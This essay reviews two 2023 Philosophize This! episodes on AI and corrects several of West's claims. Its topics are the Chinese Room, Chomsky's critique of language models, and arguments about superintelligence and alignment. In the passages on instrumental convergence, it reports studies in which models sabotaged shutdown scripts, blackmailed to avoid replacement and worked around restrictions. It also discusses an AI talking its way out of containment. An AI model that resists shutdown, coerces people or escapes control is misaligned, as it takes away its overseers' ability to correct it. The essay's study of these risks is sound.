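AI came into *Philosophize This!* in the summer of 2023, as the next topic in a series on the philosophy of mind. In *Is Artificial Intelligence really an existential risk?*, West (2023) tells new listeners to start the series at episode 178, on whether consciousness is worth talking about. He then covered the theory that consciousness is an illusion, followed by free will. He ended episode 182 with a self-driving car, which seems from the outside to choose its own route although people programmed it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, was a natural next subject because it raised a similar question about thinking.

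West had come near the topic once before, in episode 95, *Are you living in a simulation?*, which was about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that our lives may be a simulation. The books West recommends with the episode are all introductions to the theory of knowledge, which suggests that computers were not his main interest then.

### The Turing test and the Chinese Room

In *Episode #183*, from July 2023, West asks whether ChatGPT is intelligent in the way a person is. He begins with the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed a test in which someone holds one text conversation with a human and another with a machine. Turing thought that if the machine can pass for the human, we may as well call it intelligent. West adds that this seems a morally safe starting point, since it means treating anything that behaves intelligently as if it were intelligent. West places Turing's work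 in the early 1900s, but Turing published the test in 1950.

The American philosopher John Searle objected that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Computers work with syntax, the rules for handling symbols, and Searle held that syntax alone can't produce semantics, the meaning of the symbols. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but nobody thinks it knows what mathematics is, and making it faster wouldn't change that.

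Searle's Chinese Room extends the point to conversation. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room while people outside push slips of paper with Chinese questions under the door. The person sees only shapes, but has a huge book of rules in English for matching them with other shapes. The person copies out the result and sends it back. To a Chinese speaker outside, the answers could look like a native speaker's, yet nobody in the room understands Chinese.

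West dates Searle's Chinese room argument to the mid-1980s, but Searle published it in 1980. West also says that people have run the experiment in the real world and that it works. Someone could stage a short version with a few prepared questions, but nobody has written a rule book good enough for open conversation. The argument doesn't depend on a real experiment, because Searle only needs the room to be imaginable.

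Searle was arguing more broadly against a type of functionalism, the view that a mind appears wherever the right processing goes on, whatever the material. He asked whether a computer made of beer cans, windmills and ropes would have a mind if someone ran the right inputs and outputs through it, and thought it obviously would not. West asks whether it isn't a little anthropocentric to suppose that only biological matter can produce a mind. Searle's answer, as West gives it, is that other materials might work, but that nobody has any grounds for equating what a computer does with what a brain does, since a computer model of digestion, for example, can't digest a pizza.

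Searle also thought that every generation compares the mind to its most impressive machine. When he was a child it was the telephone switchboard, and West repeats his other example, that Leibniz compared the mind to a mill. But Leibniz's argument supports Searle's position and resembles the later Chinese Room. Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine as if it were a mill, and said that a visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception.

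West uses "strong AI" to mean AI that matches or exceeds a human being. This is similar to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and act across open-ended tasks at least as well as a person. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. Even if a machine could do everything a person can do, Searle would deny that its program gave it any understanding.

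### Chomsky's case against language models

West then imagines a listener who thinks all this was fair in 1985 but that ChatGPT is a different kind of thing, "trained on billions of parameters of information". This confuses a large language model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, with its training data, which is the text developers use to set those numbers. The mistake doesn't affect the listener's main point, which is that finding patterns in enormous amounts of text and using them to predict the next word may not be so far from what people do with experience.

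West takes the reply from the American linguist Noam Chomsky, who had co-written "The False Promise of ChatGPT" for the New York Times that March. Chomsky distinguishes engineering, which builds useful things such as bridges, from science, which tries to explain the world. He accepts that language models may be useful for transcription and translation. In his view, the best scientific explanations are often improbable given what people already believe.

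West illustrates this with a falling apple. Aristotle thought it fell because the earth was its natural place, Newton explained it by gravity and Einstein by the curvature of spacetime. A language model trained on the writings of Aristotle's time would never have come up with Einstein's answer, because it would produce whatever those writings made most probable. No one in Aristotle's time came up with it either. Einstein had Newton's physics, nineteenth-century geometry and many measurements to work from, so a fairer comparison would give the model the same material.

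Chomsky also complains that language models miss good answers that are rare in the training data and produce sentences that are grammatical but make no sense. West says that a model asked for the periodic table would list the real elements and then add impossible ones, including unobtanium from science fiction, but current models list the elements correctly.

West also reads out a passage saying that language models don't understand their content or make new discoveries, then reveals that ChatGPT wrote it when he asked it to defend itself. It is a good joke, but if ChatGPT doesn't understand what it is saying, its agreement with Chomsky is not evidence that he is right.

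Much stronger evidence has since appeared against the claim that language models cannot make discoveries. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs, but the determinant can be calculated quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable method using only addition and multiplication, because no fixed power of the grid's size limits the number of steps needed as the grid grows. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

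No earlier text contained such a proof, so an AI system that begins by learning from existing text can do more than repeat what is common in it. That defeats the argument as West presents it. Chomsky could reply that he was describing the models of 2023, and that developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions and give them a long time to work on a problem. He could add that a mathematical proof is not a theory of why apples fall. These are reasonable points, but by making them he would give up the claim that prediction from data rules out discovery in principle.

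The proofs don't settle the argument with Searle, because he accepted from the start that the answers coming out of the room could be perfect. A proof checker is almost a pure example of what he meant by syntax, since it confirms each step by applying rules and nobody supposes that it understands the theorem. People who think understanding is the ability to use ideas correctly in new situations will count the proofs as strong evidence of understanding, but it is hard to think of a theorem that would persuade people who agree with Searle.

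### What West says in his own name

Most of episode 183 presents Searle's and Chomsky's thinking. Near the end, West says "this is ME talking not Noam Chomsky" and gives his own view that AI is already very dangerous, even if language models are nowhere near AGI, because people believe they are close.

He blames this belief on what he calls a three-headed monster. Technology companies exaggerate what they have made to attract funding, and media companies repeat the exaggeration to get clicks. Some people have an almost religious faith in the future and expect a "technojesus" to solve every problem. Others have seen enough films that they want to be living through an AI revolution, and this colours how they read the news.

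People who believe this may treat a chatbot as an oracle. West worries that they will ask it how to live and forget that a few people at a company, with their own agendas, chose its training data. They might even want it to make political decisions, believing that it has no biases and can simulate the future from every perspective. If a decision made no sense to them, they would blame their own feeble minds and have faith in the chatbot.

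Much of this holds up, because people can trust a machine too much whether it is weak or strong, and they may be more tempted to obey a very capable one. West's charge of "false hype" looks weaker after three more years of progress, since a company can exaggerate to raise money and still be roughly right about where the technology is going. He also treated the idea that ChatGPT was scouring the internet for answers as a misunderstanding, but chatbots now routinely search the web.

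West then returns to Chomsky, who thinks that worrying about AI takes time away from nuclear war and climate change. West says he is trying to spread these ideas, but he doesn't make clear whether he shares Chomsky's ranking of the dangers. He devoted the next episode to people who would reject that ranking.

### Episode 184 and the possibility of a new species

Early in *Episode #184*, released on August 2, 2023, West gives the most common answer to the Chinese Room, the systems reply. The person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but no single neuron in a speaker's brain understands language either, so perhaps the understanding belongs to the whole system. West leaves out Searle's response from the 1980 paper. Searle imagined the person memorizing the rule book and working outdoors. The person would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese.

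West soon sets aside the question of human-like thought. He defines intelligence as the ability to understand, learn, solve problems, adapt to new situations and achieve objectives, and says that ChatGPT already qualifies to some degree. This moves too quickly, because the definition includes understanding, which is what Searle denied. West is more convincing when he says that a machine could be dangerous without a mind or consciousness. He thinks a machine equivalent of the human mind is probably decades away, but that AI companies are aiming instead for general intelligence, which would amount to creating a new species.

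In 2023 West still classed ChatGPT as narrow intelligence, alongside chess computers, although he noted that it did many things nobody had optimized it to do. He suggested that general intelligence might emerge from 50 or 100 narrow systems working together, but said that nobody knew. He compared the idea with Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness, in which many parallel processes create the impression of a single mind.

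To describe what might follow, West turns to Sam Harris, one of the New Atheist writers who had impressed him when he was a teenager. Harris asks people to accept that intelligence doesn't depend on biological matter, so it could run on silicon, and that people will keep making progress, at whatever speed. From these two premises, he concludes that machines will eventually reach human intelligence and go far beyond it.

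West then says he thinks such a machine might see a person the way people see a honeybee. No explanation could make bees worry about racism in schools, because they can't understand the problem. A superintelligence might likewise have concerns that people can't understand. It could also do great harm without malice, as builders kill thousands of insects while putting up a house. Harris adapted this point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

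### The sceptic and the worried speaker

West admits that all this can sound like people in wizard costumes playing a game in the woods, where anyone who wants to join must first accept the premises. He tests this complaint with a dialogue between a sceptic and someone worried about AI.

The sceptic first says that a machine will have no survival instinct unless somebody programs one in. The worried speaker answers with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require some of the same intermediate steps. West quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who observes that somebody baking a cheesecake and somebody flying to Australia both need energy and need to stay alive for the next five minutes. A machine with almost any goal would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off.

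The worried speaker adds, "We've run the experiments", which was an overstatement in 2023, when the case for instrumental convergence was mostly theoretical. Researchers had some mathematical results about idealized agents, and had seen simple learning programs disable an off switch in toy worlds. They had also found that larger language models were more likely to give answers expressing a preference not to be shut down, which is different from acting on one.

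Better evidence came in 2025, when Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, found that some models interfered with a shutdown script to finish a task, occasionally after being explicitly told to let the script run. The same year, Anthropic placed models from several companies in a fictional office, where many of them resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. In evaluations in 2026, some agents also worked around restrictions that kept them from finishing a task.

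These results fit the theory, but they came from artificial situations, and in some tests clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance to shutdown. The models may also have been imitating stories about AI, or may have learned in training to put finishing the task first. Still, West's speaker turned out to be closer to right than the evidence at the time gave reason to expect.

Next the sceptic doubts that greater intelligence brings hostility, arguing that a deer is far more intelligent than a spider, but campers don't lie awake worrying about deer. The worried speaker grants that a superintelligence might be kind but, borrowing a line from Harris, calls this a strange thing to be confident about.

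This leads to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals match what people want and keep them matched as people's values change. Yudkowsky argues that developers know how to shape a system's outward behaviour but not the goals inside it. In Bostrom's paperclip maximizer thought experiment, people give a powerful AI the harmless-looking goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and it ends up mining the planet, and then human bodies, for material. West adds a grislier example, in which an AI that must reduce cancer without killing anyone keeps people's heads alive in jars, because most cancers occur in the body.

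The sceptic suggests unplugging the machine if it gets out of control. Russell compares this to playing a much stronger chess computer and planning to checkmate it as soon as it starts winning. Keeping the machine locked in a secure system is more promising, but software has bugs and the machine might persuade somebody to let it out. Russell imagines an adult in a prison run by five-year-olds who are about to burn the place down. Even an adult who wished the children well might trick one of them into opening the door.

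The worried speaker gets the better of every exchange, and West says that such a person would think the sceptic was at an earlier stage of understanding. This is a little unfair to the sceptic, though West partly makes up for it afterwards by presenting the objections of Harris's critics. They say that Harris assumes intelligence is just information processing and neglects the body's possible role in it. They also say that progress might stall once the easy gains are gone, or that the hardware might prove impossible or too expensive. The further reading on the episode's web page, Philosophize This!'s *Is Artificial Intelligence really an existential threat?*, is less balanced. The three books listed, by Brian Christian, Russell and Max Tegmark, all take the risks seriously, and none makes the sceptic's case.

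### West's closing position

West opens the episode by asking whether technology is a neutral tool that is good or bad only according to its use. By the end he answers, speaking for himself, that it is not. A new technology always lets people do things they couldn't do before and takes other things away. Governments usually regulate a technology only after it has done damage, which was fine for vacuum pumps and blenders. West thinks the stakes are now too high for that, and that people need to think about dangerous technologies before companies release them.

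West sees a kind of alignment problem already in social media, so his argument doesn't depend on AGI ever arriving. If a company sets its algorithm to maximize engagement, and people engage with lies and political anger, the algorithm will show them both. West asks, without answering, whether new technologies need something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which checks medicines before they go on sale, and whether the government would be the right body to run it.

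He then says a ban on AGI would not work because there is too much money to be made, graphics chips are everywhere, and knowledge of the algorithms is easy to get. He says any pause would be temporary, and some people feel that all they can do is win the race. He ends by warning anyone cheering on the race that they may one day face something that regards them as a school science project.

This is hard to reconcile with his call for checks before release, because checks are useless if nobody can enforce them. West probably overstated how hard enforcement would be. Training the strongest models takes enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford, which gives governments something to inspect. But he was right that knowledge spreads, and once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it.

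### After August 2023

Episode 185, *Should we prepare for an AI revolution?*, followed on August 10, 2023. West had said it would be about narrow AI and how it was already affecting society. By September he had moved on to Byung-Chul Han, and AI has not been the subject of a series since.

The clearest later link to AI is episode 238, on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (October 8, 2025). In the listing, West describes a mixture of Romantic and Enlightenment attitudes that leads to problems "without the proper oversight". He doesn't mention AI there, but the novel's story of a man who makes a living being and fails to take responsibility for it is close to the worry he raised in episode 184. None of the next nine episodes, which run to May 2026, is mainly about technology.

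West's treatment of AI changed most between episodes 183 and 184. In the first he warned about people who believed that AGI was near, and in the second he warned that nobody could tell how near it was. He drew on Chomsky in the first and on Harris and Russell in the second, so it is hard to say how far his own opinion moved. In *Interview with Stephen West of “Philosophize This!”*, in early 2025, he described the show's turn towards AI as an attempt to cover such issues and did not say whether he had changed his mind about any of them.
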